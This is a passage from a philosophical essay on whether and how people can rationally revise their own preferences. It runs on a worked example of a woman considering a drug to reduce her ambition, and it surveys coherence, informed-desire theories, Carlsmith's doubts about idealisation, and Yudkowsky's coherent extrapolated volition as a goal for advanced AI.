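An evolutionary origin can't be enough to discredit a standard, because it would then also discredit the standards that led us to worry about origins. We can still use evolved standards to catch mistakes when those standards conflict. Mara's concern for her friends can help her notice how her ambition affects them, even if both feelings once helped her ancestors reproduce.

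A person can also check whether a preference is affecting her evaluation of that same preference. Suppose Mara wants to be free of her ambition partly because she hopes people will admire her modesty. That hope is part of the same wish for rank that she wants to remove. She can ask how much being free of ambition would be worth to her if nobody ever found out. If the figure drops from 2.0 to 1.3, her treated life scores 4.4 + 1.3 = 5.7, and she should refuse the treatment.

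This kind of check works only when Mara has another preference that conflicts with the one she is checking. If all her standards share the same fault, neither Frankfurt nor Korsgaard gives her a way to find it by reflection alone.

### Making preferences fit together

Another way to revise preferences from within is to remove the conflicts among them. *The Desire Machine* lists five plausible requirements of coherence:

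1. Don't desire both that something happens and that it doesn't.
2. Don't desire something you know is impossible.
3. If you desire one thing and desire another, desire both together.
4. Desire the means to what you desire.
5. Don't desire something while desiring not to desire it.

Some of these need qualifying, since someone may want to marry either of two people without wanting to marry both. But the general idea is to move towards reflective equilibrium. In ethics, this is the state in which particular judgements and general principles have been adjusted until they fit together. Here, the aim is to make desires fit together. A change is rational if it brings the agent closer to that state. This allows gradual changes that develop from what the agent already wants and rules out entering the desire machine.

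If Mara wants rank and also wants not to want it, she violates the last requirement. The treatment would remove the conflict, but so would a drug that made her proud of her ambition. Coherence gives her a reason to change one of the two desires but doesn't determine which.

*The Desire Machine* raises three objections to relying on coherence. One is that desires have no clear counterpart to the new observations that keep people's beliefs connected to the world as they revise them. Dale Dorsey proposed in 2010 that the data for desires could be people's judgements about how good a life is, based on having lived it. But a person in the desire machine would judge their life to be excellent, and each person lives only one life and so provides only one piece of data.

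This objection seems too strong, because people also learn from shorter experiences. If Mara takes a month off work, she may find that long evenings with her friends bore her, or that she barely thinks about promotion. Either discovery would be useful evidence about what she wants. Her experiences after the treatment would be weaker evidence, for the same reason that former patients' reports are.

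Coherence is also too easy to achieve. A person with no desires is perfectly coherent, but we would think it better for them to have some. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia was terrible, yet it fitted well with his other desires. In other cases the requirement is too strict. What an adult wants is hardly a coherent extension of what they wanted at five, so coherence can't explain why it is acceptable for our desires to change as we grow up.

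The last objection is that coherence may give someone a reason not to enter the desire machine without implying that people inside are badly off. Anyone who measures well-being by satisfied desires would then have to say that a person shouldn't enter even though entering would be better for them. And if someone entered by accident, coherence would give them no reason to leave, because their desires would now be coherent and satisfied.

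### Approving each step without approving the end

Even if each change must be modest, the changes can add up. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses, even for $1 million. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could save lives by giving the money to charity.

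Suppose Gandhi is offered $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill lowers his reluctance to kill by one percentage point. At first he would be willing to take five, for $5 million, and stop at 95% of his original reluctance. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he cares slightly less about pacifism, and 90% no longer seems so bad. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with someone 5% more murderous than himself, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

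Mara could slide in the same way. Suppose the clinic splits her treatment into two half-doses. The first would lower her weight on rank to 0.4 and give her a life with rank 5.5 and friendship 6. The second would lower it to 0.2 and give her the treated life she has been considering. The clinic also pays her for each half-dose, and each payment is worth 0.4 points to her under any weights. The scores below for each life include the payments but leave out any second-order preference.

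| Weight on rank used for scoring | No treatment | One half-dose | Two half-doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Mara accepts the first half-dose because 6.1 is more than 6.0. After it, her weight on rank is 0.4, and with that weight she accepts the second because 6.4 is more than 6.2. She approved each step by the preferences she had at the time, but she has ended up with a life she would have scored only 5.2 at the start.

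An agent that foresees how its changed self will choose can avoid this. It treats the first step as choosing everything that follows, so Mara would compare 6.0 with 5.2 and refuse even the first half-dose. But then she misses the 6.1 she could have had by stopping halfway, just as Gandhi would turn down money for a change that left him almost the same.

Alexander's remedy is to fix a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or leave his most treasured possessions with a friend who has instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit works as a Schelling point, a somewhat arbitrary line that matters because people treat it as the place to stop. The oath is enough only if Gandhi still cares about keeping it after five pills. If the pills also weakened his respect for promises, he would need the friend, who would have to ignore the later Gandhi's wish to move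 the limit to 90%.

Suber is more willing to accept where a series of steps leads. He describes "desire surfing", in which an agent changes itself to satisfy one desire, acquires another as a side effect, changes itself to satisfy that one, and so on, possibly forever. If the agent consents to each step, he thinks, we lose much of our basis for condemning the result. Many sensible adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. He makes an exception for changes that harm others without their consent, which would cover Gandhi's case. He also thinks the consent may be invalid if the agent acquired the new desire only through clumsy surgery on itself.

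The disagreement is partly about whether an agent's original preferences deserve special protection. A limit on change set by the original Gandhi protects his pacifism, but one set by a six-year-old might prevent her from growing up. A limit fixed in advance keeps the agent close to its original preferences, so the limit is only as good as those preferences.

### Losing the ability to notice a mistake

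Consent also means less if a change damages the judgement behind it. Suber thinks the danger is greatest for a mind that can alter itself precisely but doesn't know what its alterations will do. He expects machines to reach that stage before people, whose tools are still crude. He imagines one machine that tries to become less narcissistic and ends up willing to use violence to get what it wants, and another that tries to cure its migraines but instead starts bringing them on, although they hurt as much as before. Some changes could leave an agent too ignorant to understand the damage or too impaired to undo it.

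One of his safeguards is a back-up copy, with a "living will" that authorises others to restore it if the change goes wrong. The agent has to define beforehand what counts as going wrong, because afterwards it may be pleased with a condition that everyone else regrets. Another safeguard is to make the change expire after a set time.

A comment on *devils offers* compares this kind of time limit to the way Windows XP handles a new screen resolution. The computer restores the old setting after a few seconds unless the user confirms the new one, in case the user can no longer see the screen. This works well when a change leaves the user unable to confirm it, but less well when the change affects the user's standards, because a treated Mara could easily press "keep" and mean it.

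Mara would do better with a drug that wears off after three months, because she could then review the results with her old preferences. She might learn that her friendships had improved more than she expected, or that she had become careless with money. But she would again be judging by her original weights, so she couldn't learn from the trial whether those weights were right.

Some signs that an agent's endorsement has gone wrong are visible to outside observers or in records the agent made beforehand. None is conclusive, because growing up can produce several of them too.

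- The agent approved only after the change. Suber doesn't count this as consent, since a change can make someone vile and also make them like it. Mara should write down her decision and her reasons before the first dose.
- The agent considered each step but never the end point. Mara's notes should say where she wants to stop and which result she would reject.
- The agent keeps moving its limit, and each new limit seems reasonable only because of the previous change.
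- The approval depends on the preference under examination, as when Mara wants to give up ambition so that people will admire her.
- The agent feels less guilty but behaves no better. If Mara still undermines her colleagues and has only stopped minding, she has lost a standard she used to fail to meet.
- The agent can no longer explain why its earlier self might have objected. Someone who has learned better can usually still describe what they used to think and what changed their mind.
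- The agent has become worse at understanding facts or weighing risks, which Suber includes among the tests of competence. Mara may not notice this herself, so her sister could ask her the same questions before and after the treatment and compare the answers.

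## Asking what a better-informed self would want

Mara can examine her ambition honestly, find nothing wrong with it, and still be mistaken about what it brings her, because she can only reflect on what she already believes. Many philosophers have therefore looked to idealised preferences, which are the preferences a person would have after a specified improvement, usually better information.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives two examples of why it might help to ask what a better-informed self would want. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone else has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if they tried it. What these people want now is a poor guide to what would be good for them, and better information would change what they want.

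Most philosophers who take this approach are subjectivists, who hold that what is good for a person depends on that person's own attitudes. In Sobel's version, having the right sort of desire for something makes it good for the person, rather than just indicating that it already was. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, rejects the approach but sees its appeal, because if a person's good had no connection with what moves them, it would be hard to explain why they should take an interest in it.

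### Foreseeing the consequences and facing the facts

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. He wanted the forecast to be "emotional as well as intellectual". Mara would have to foresee both her next promotion and how it would feel to go home that evening with nobody to tell.

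Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a longer procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, which needs no therapist. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person starts with the science of their day, other facts supported by publicly available evidence, and the principles of logic. From these they take every item that would affect particular desires and picture each one vividly and repeatedly. The procedure uses no value judgements. Brandt defines a thing as good if the person would desire it after completing the procedure.

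The repetition matters because a desire can outlast the belief behind it. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him won't stop when he reads that most dogs are harmless, but he might if he reminds himself of this every time he meets one. Mara could likewise remind herself, whenever a promotion tempts her, how little the last one did for her friendships.

Evolved tastes may be harder to shift in this way. The forager kept her taste for honey after learning about nutrition, because the taste never depended on what she believed. If she still had it after picturing those facts every day for a year, Brandt would have to count it as rational, even though it no longer does her any good.

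### Why the informed self gives advice

A fully informed version of a person is a poor model for that person because it already knows what they still need to find out. A LessWrong essay by crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be useful for them to look up the times, but their fully informed self wouldn't want to, because it would already know them. Similarly, Mara should question former patients about the treatment, although a fully informed Mara wouldn't bother.

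Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. Metapsychology's review of his essay collection *Facts, Values, and Norms* quotes the procedure. We imagine giving an actual person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, so that he becomes A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, rather than what he wants for himself.

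Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, whether or not he was thirsty himself, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

An adviser also has to allow for the actual person's weaknesses. Michael Smith, who defends a similar account, borrows the case of a squash player who has just lost badly and feels like hitting his opponent with his racquet. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player might lash out if he got that close, so his fully rational self would want him to leave the court.

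Suppose Mara's informed self would give rank a weight of 0.2 and friendship 0.8. If the actual Mara stopped competing without changing what she wanted, she might be so resentful that her friendships stayed at 3 while her rank fell to 2. By her informed self's weights, that life scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8, compared with 4.0 for her present life and 6.8 for her life after the treatment. Her adviser would want her to have the treatment, but would rather she kept competing than gave up resentfully.

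Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self can't want me to have a desire that it would be irrational for me to have. I must be able to acquire the desire rationally, and whether I can depends on what my informed self could reliably convey to me. If Mara's informed self knew that she would love keeping bees, but could tell her nothing that would make this believable, it couldn't reasonably want her to want a hive.

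### Correcting a preference or replacing it

Suppose Mara puts a weight of 0.6 on rank, and 0.4 of that comes from her false belief that people befriend those who outrank them. She thinks she wants rank entirely for its own sake. Once she learns that the belief is false and how much her ambition depends on it, that 0.4 goes to friendship, which is what she was after. Her informed weights are 0.2 for rank and 0.8 for friendship, the same weights the treatment would have given her.

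The table shows what happens if more or less of her ambition rests on the mistake.

| Part of the 0.6 that rests on the false belief | Informed weights (rank, friendship) | Life without treatment | Life with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

The verdict changes when the mistaken part reaches about 0.15, so an adviser only needs to know whether more than a quarter of Mara's ambition is a mistake.

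If the false belief accounts for the full 0.4, Mara can get the better life without the drug by competing less and seeing her friends more. The drug might even backfire, because it changes how much she wants each thing but not what she believes. After taking it, she might still think that rank wins friends, and since she would care twice as much about friendship, she would have a strong reason to go on competing.

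This is the difference between correcting a preference and replacing it. Information corrects Mara's wish for rank because the wish depended partly on a false belief that rank wins friends. If rank did win friends in her office, the same inquiry would leave her weights unchanged, but the drug would still lower her weight on rank. So before changing a preference, it is worth asking which belief the change would correct, and whether the change would still happen if that belief were true.

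Suppose Mara's whole wish for rank is a final preference. She could learn how promotions affect friendships and still want to outrank people just as much. Learning that selection favoured such wishes wouldn't correct hers either, unless she wanted rank partly because of a mistaken belief about where the wish came from. She might learn that rank will harm her friendships more than she expected, but that would change the scores of her options, not the weights. If the scores already account for that harm, she would still refuse the treatment.

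On Smith's account in *The Moral Problem* (1994), final preferences can change too. His fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes bringing one's desires closer to reflective equilibrium, which may mean adding a general desire that makes sense of several particular ones.

For example, Mara may want junior colleagues to get credit for their work, and want her friends to be frank with her. A general wish to deal with people as equals would unify these desires, and her wish to outrank everyone would conflict with it. A fully rational Mara might then give up the wish for rank even though it wasn't based on a mistake. But she may also be proud of her marathon times and her designs, and a general wish to excel would connect that pride to her wish for rank instead. Smith thinks fully rational people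 would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. It is unclear what would guarantee this, since someone who started with a weight of 0.9 on rank could make their other desires fit with it.

### The same facts, put differently

Thinking about facts can change a person's desires without correcting them. Velleman argues against Brandt that people can represent the same facts in many ways, which can affect their desires differently. If so, there may be no single answer to what someone would want after picturing the facts vividly.

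Suppose Mara's friends had dinner together on eleven Fridays last year while she worked late. She could picture her empty chair or herself at her desk, finishing the design she became known for. Both pictures are accurate and vivid. If dwelling on the first lowered her weight on rank to 0.3, she would score her present life 4.5 and the treated one 6.2. If dwelling on the second lowered it only to 0.5, she would score her present life 5.5 and the treated one 5.0, and she would refuse the treatment.

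Brandt could reply that she should use every accurate picture. But someone still has to decide how often she looks at each one and which she sees last, and science and logic don't settle that. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the broader worry that a person may have many possible idealised selves who disagree.

The objection is strong against a definition that needs a unique answer. It matters less when the preference depends on a plain mistake, because Mara will stop believing that rank wins friends whether she learns otherwise from a graph or from a friend. In other cases, she can reword the choice and see whether her answer changes, as she could when checking her attachment to her present self.

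### Whether one mind could compare every life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that this approach is unworkable. To compare all the lives open to someone, an informed self needs to know what each would be like. Sobel thinks people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. In his example, someone who has had many kisses can't find out what another one would have been like as their first.

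He thinks the most promising solution would be for the informed self to live each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and then recover all the memories at the end. The essay by crazy88 explains why he still thinks this fails:

- Suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. A monk's contentment could look dull to someone who also remembers being a racing driver, so the informed self might misjudge both lives.
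- The process might drive the informed self insane. We could require it to stay sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the original person would.
- After so many richer lives, the informed self might think the actual person would be better off dead, much as people might think about their own lives after severe brain damage. This could reflect the contrast more than how bad the actual life is.

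Sobel also points out that a person's outlook changes over time, so they would have a different informed self at each age. Mara's informed self at 35 might disagree with her informed self at 60. To combine their advice, we would need to decide how much weight to give each, and full information doesn't settle that, just as it didn't for her ordinary selves.

Rosati (1995) develops this difficulty further in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing between these lives means cultivating some sensibilities or stifling them, whereas choosing between two flavours of ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes. To appreciate either life fully, someone has to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so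 changeable that it might have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser would have any authority. It would need emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. An adviser to a tactless person, for instance, would have to empathise with the friends that person hurts, but someone without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

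Rosati objects in part that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, when she may have ideals that conflict with them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that we can count those ideals among her motives. This helps only if Mara already wants to care less about rank, in which case an adviser who shares that ideal isn't a stranger to her.

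A defender could imagine a mind powerful enough to keep every life in mind without distortion or madness. Sobel's best answer, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limits such a mind lacks play a fundamental part in how we come to value things. The more powerful such an adviser is, the less reason Mara has to think that its preferences are hers. This answer seems right, and it is a strong reason not to define her good as whatever an all-knowing version of her would want for her.

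But a standard can require less knowledge. Norlin thinks that Rosati's arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything, and that Rosati might accept a standard based on everything the person is capable of knowing. Murphy also allows that a more modest requirement might avoid both Rosati's criticisms and Sobel's.

In one modest version of this idea, Brandt limits the better-informed self to the science of the person's day. Loeb objects that this would make a person's good depend implausibly on the date. Smoking, for example, could have been good for someone in 1900 just because nobody had yet shown how much harm it does. Dropping the limit raises another of Loeb's worries, that learning enough could take lifetimes.

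How much this matters depends on how we use idealised preferences. A definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, but a method for finding out what is good for someone can be useful even if it sometimes errs. The essay by crazy88 draws this distinction in discussing coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI systems to act on what humanity would want if it knew more. Mara has only two lives to compare, so she doesn't have to live every possible life first. She can check whether rank wins friends and ask how former patients' lives went. If she finds a false belief behind her ambition, the example of Loeb's smoker gives her no reason to keep it.

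### Why a subjectivist would idealise

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why subjectivists should care about informed preferences. He compares a desire to a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's judgement if they are trying to detect a value that exists independently. But subjectivists think desires make things good for a person, so there seems to be nothing for improved desires to get right.

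Subjectivists could say that informed desires give more plausible results, since few people think it is good for Lonnie to drink the milk. Enoch replies that many theories could fit the same results, so a theory needs some further reason behind it. Subjectivists could also point out that people ordinarily gather information before trusting their own wants, but Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent value to discover.

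Enoch does allow subjectivists one way to avoid his conclusion, by admitting that they are revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Sobel notes that Brandt and Railton, among others, presented their accounts this way, so Enoch's conclusion is weaker than it first appears.

Sobel's own answer in 2009 is that people can be right or wrong about what their options would be like. To test carefully which ice cream someone likes best, we might have them cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order. These precautions make sense even if nobody has any idea which flavour they will prefer. Likewise, if a person would stop wanting something once they learned what it was like, then in a sense they wanted only what they imagined it to be. Sobel thinks this gives subjectivists a reason to prefer informed desires that doesn't appeal to any independent value.

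Enoch also argues that only a person's actual desires can connect their good to them as they are. Sobel replies that people don't feel alienated from desires they would have if they knew more. Travellers, for example, happily ask locals which restaurants are good. And if every actual desire counts, so do the ones a person disowns, such as an unwilling addict's craving, and counting those does little to make the person's good feel more like their own. Enoch defended his position again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

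Sobel has the stronger argument where information is concerned. Mara was wrong about what rank would bring, and a subjectivist can correct that belief without assuming that friendship is worth more than rank. But Sobel's answer justifies only changes that give her a more accurate picture of her options. Her sister might propose asking what Mara would want if she were both better informed and more compassionate. The added compassion would change what Mara likes rather than what she knows. If her sister included compassion because she already thought friendship mattered more, Enoch's charge of rigging the answer would be fair.

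The philosopher Donald Hubin answers Enoch's challenge another way, by counting only a person's actual final preferences. On his view, information just helps people work out how to satisfy them. When Mara learns that rank doesn't win friends, she finds out that part of her wish for rank was never a final preference. His view and Sobel's give the same result in that case, but they can differ if learning what close friendship is like gives her a final preference she didn't have before. Sobel could count that preference even before she had it, but Hubin would count it only afterwards.

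Dorsey thinks critics and defenders have both overlooked that idealisation can play different roles in a subjectivist theory. He argues that subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. The distinction matters for the Mara who gives rank a weight of 0.6 at the office and 0.3 at home. She may know everything relevant about both lives and still have no settled view of them. More facts won't help her then, and Sobel's defence of information doesn't show how to decide which weight is hers.

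## Choosing among ways to idealise

Mara gives rank a weight of 0.6 at the office and 0.3 at home. An adviser who wants to follow her idealised preferences has to say how an idealised Mara would settle this conflict. She could think alone for a year, argue with her friends, or look for a principle that fits most of her other wants. Each method might leave her with a different weight.

In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, Joe Carlsmith asks what could make one way of idealising values the right one. He is discussing idealising subjectivism, which had been roughly his best guess about what value is.

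The method can't improve Mara's knowledge and reasoning while holding her values fixed, because the point of idealising her is to work out what her values are. Carlsmith illustrates the problem by imagining a robot that maximises paperclips. If its programmers wrote that goal into one part of its code, they could make the robot cleverer and check that the goal hadn't changed. But they could also read the goal in the code, so they wouldn't need to idealise the robot to discover it. People's wants, beliefs and habits of thought are too tangled to read in this way.

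### A self too well informed to understand

Carlsmith thinks a fully informed mind would be more like a god than like the knowledgeable but otherwise ordinary person philosophers often assume. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. In the world galaxy Joe would most like to create, patterns of light bounce off tiny mirror-like machines, carrying out a computation that no human has the concepts to describe. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

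By assumption, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same enhancement. He still has to decide whether to trust the enhancement, since it may have shown galaxy Joe something precious or just turned him into a stranger. We wouldn't decide whether to put down a sick dog by asking what the dog would want with a godlike mind, and Carlsmith finds it hard to say why people should be different.

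The same doubt arises in ordinary life. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or bad arguments. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If she read it, she would say that it had opened her eyes, but now she considers it brainwashing. Anyone defining her idealised self has to decide whether that self has read the book.

One possible sign of manipulation is that the method would have worked with any message. If a hypnotist could make Mara want anything, she has little reason to trust the wants he gives her. But people also grow attached to whichever town they are raised in, and few would call that manipulation. The test also misses the novel, which works only because of what it says. If a speaker persuades people that two plus two is five, we can check the sum. A subjectivist can't check Mara's new values in the same way,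 because they think no independent fact settles what she should value.

### Choosing a procedure without consulting the agent

Carlsmith first considers whether we could justify a procedure without mentioning the person's own attitudes. He finds full information the most attractive candidate, because someone who knew every fact would have nothing left to learn from the world and so no reason to put off deciding.

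But Mara would still have to decide how much to want rank for its own sake. Carlsmith argues that if the facts she has now can't determine this, the complete set of facts can't either.

The procedure therefore needs a way to resolve conflicts, and the choice of method can change the verdict. Suppose an idealised Mara averages her office and home weightings. If she counts them equally, she gets a weight of 0.45 on rank. The untreated life then scores 5.25 and the treated one 5.3, so she should narrowly accept the treatment. If she instead counts them in proportion to the hours she spends in each state of mind, and she spends two-thirds of her waking hours at work, she gets a weight of 0.5. The untreated life then scores 5.5 and the treated one 5.0, so she should refuse.

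Reflective equilibrium has the same problem, because someone has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. In science, we can find a balance that works by checking which theories turn out to be accurate, but Carlsmith asks why that balance should carry over to values if there is nothing for them to be accurate about. Others have suggested having many copies of a person debate, trade and vote, but the copies would need rules for voting. Requiring the idealised self to be calm also favours some values over others, and the facts don't show why Mara should decide when she is calm rather than passionate.

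### How the order of experiences can matter

The result may also depend on the order in which the idealised self learns things, which philosophers call path dependence. In Carlsmith's example, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met someone else first, he might have ended up with very different values.

Even with full information, the order of someone's experiences can affect which values they end up with. Suppose Mara is going to spend a month with her oldest friends and read the biography of a driven engineer. The month will lower the weight she gives to rank by 0.15 whenever it happens. If that weight is above 0.5 when she reads the biography, she will find the engineer inspiring, and the book will raise it by 0.2. If it is below 0.5, she will find him sad, and the book will lower it by 0.2.

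Her weight starts at 0.6. If she reads the biography first, it rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.65 after she sees her friends. If she sees her friends first, it falls to 0.45, then to 0.25 after she reads the biography. She has the same two experiences and knows the same facts either way, but she refuses the treatment in the first case and accepts it in the second.

A small difference at the start can have an equally large effect. Suppose Mara looks for books and people that suit whichever of the two things she cares about more, and each time she does, the distance between her weight on rank and 0.5 doubles.

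| Rounds of reflection | Weight on rank, starting at 0.51 | Weight on rank, starting at 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

At the start, both versions of Mara would refuse the treatment. After five rounds, one version scores the untreated life 7.1 and the treated life 3.1, while the other scores them 3.9 and 6.9.

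These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly reflection magnifies small differences. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers some anecdotal evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had on a particular day when they were about six, and who tend to doubt that the thought was inevitable. Their memories may exaggerate how much one day mattered, but their account is plausible for at least some values.

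### Letting the agent choose the procedure

Since the facts don't single out a procedure, we could use the one Mara prefers. If she trusts long conversations with friends more than solitary thought, her idealised self should have long conversations.

Carlsmith's first objection is that people can be as conflicted about procedures as about anything else. Mara may trust clear-headed analysis when she is at the office, but how she feels after a good evening when she is at home. Telling her to resolve this conflict by her favourite method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to choose one by voting under the best system.

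Even if she had a clear favourite, it isn't obvious why her views about procedures should overrule her other wants. Watson raised a similar objection to giving second-order preferences special authority. Many idealising theories also require the final preferences to be consistent, even if that means giving up something the person cares about. She may value consistency, but putting it above everything else would need a further defence. In another essay, Carlsmith says he is dissatisfied with two common defences, a bare preference for consistency and the wish to avoid trades that return a person to where they started, but with less money.

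This approach also makes Mara's choice of procedure infallible. If she endorses a procedure and then learns that it would make her abandon her friends, she should be able to count that against the procedure. But if her present endorsement settles which procedure is authoritative, she has to follow it. Some people would also choose a procedure that locked in their current beliefs before they had learned much. We could appeal to what they would choose if they were better informed, but then we would no longer be relying on their actual attitudes.

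### Letting the idealised agent choose

The remaining option is to use whichever procedure an idealised Mara would choose. This is circular, because we need to know how to idealise her before we can ask her.

We could break the circle by looking for a procedure that a person would endorse after going through it. Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed Mara into wanting only paperclips, she would be grateful, since the process taught her to pursue what she now thinks is worth pursuing. The surgery that makes her want only rank might pass for the same reason.

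We could instead keep making the process more thorough. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more checking every step. But he can't see why it should be ten copies and not a hundred, or why nobody should check the checkers. In practice, people stop when they run out of time or money. A definition of what is valuable can't be based on those limits, because any process we pick might contain a mistake that a longer one would have caught.

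### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to describe a full procedure uses parts of all three approaches. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what people should tell a superintelligent AI to do if they could give it any goal. He proposed that it should begin by working out what humanity would want under certain improvements. He describes them in a series of short clauses:

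- "Knew more." Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B.
- "Thought faster." With another week to think, someone might find a much simpler way to get what they want. Yudkowsky also includes thinking more cleverly.
- "Were more the people we wished we were." Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but he really hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the extrapolation leaves the plan out.
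- "Had grown up farther together." The AI should predict how people would influence one another, since nobody develops their values alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges." If humanity's wishes depend on decisions it hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere." The AI should act where people's wishes agree, taking account of how strong and clear they are. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might block a weak, confused one held by 60%.
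- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated." People may have desires that they wouldn't want the AI to count.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted." The procedure can rewrite itself, or replace itself with something else that people would prefer.

The first two improvements don't depend on what people want to be like, the third uses their wishes about themselves, and the last two let the improved selves revise the method. Yudkowsky says it would be circular to ask how someone would define wisdom if they were wiser, because we would already need a definition. He says the extrapolation has to start from the present self. We can ask how that person would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask the improved self how to take the next step.

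This avoids the simplest form of circularity, but the first steps still affect the final result. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, as long as the result is a good place to live. Someone still has to judge what counts as good, and he relies on people's existing values for that.

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI and related subjects, applies the idea to a single person and considers a pill that makes its user think murder is right. The pill wouldn't make murder right, just as a pill that changed how many apples someone saw on a table wouldn't change the number of apples. What is right for the user still depends on extrapolating the self who hasn't taken the pill. The article also proposes separating valid arguments from those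 that only manipulate a person's brain, using conditions that we would endorse. This helps when people agree on the conditions, but the altruist and the egoist she would become may disagree about whether the novel meets them.

### When people want different things

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect agreement. People often disagree because they have different beliefs about the facts or haven't thought a problem through, and knowing more and thinking better would help with both. He also thinks kind wishes tend to reinforce one another, because people who love everyone want compatible things, while the wishes of two groups who hate each other cancel out.

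He doesn't assume that this will be enough. If humanity has no coherent wishes, the procedure should report that and stop, and the AI shouldn't invent an answer. He would let the AI's builders try a few other plausible definitions of what humanity wants before giving up.

The essay also suggests how to handle advice from a self like galaxy Joe. Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation goes by how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person, ranging from results they would readily agree with to ones they would find incomprehensible. He suggests that very distant selves should find it easier to veto an action than to demand one. If those selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one today could understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with cheesecake.

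Under this rule, Joe doesn't have to build galaxy Joe's mirrors. But galaxy Joe also objects to the puppies, and if his objection counts as a veto, Joe can build neither. The rule is safer when doing nothing is an acceptable option.

Yudkowsky soon decided that rules like this shouldn't be part of the starting procedure, because they might make it too hard to agree on a better one. In 2004 he called the essay obsolete because it had confused a procedure for asking what people want with a description of a world they might like to live in, but he still recommended the procedure as a starting point. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* goes further, reporting that he considered the whole idea obsolete almost immediately.

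He became more cautious about using it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as an ideal goal for an extremely advanced AI, but only if the builders are very confident that they can give the AI a complicated goal. It calls the goal weird, partly because it refers back to itself, and recommends that the first such AI carry out limited tasks instead. If the procedure finds that people agree they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If the procedure finds no agreement on anything, its designers have probably defined people's wishes badly.

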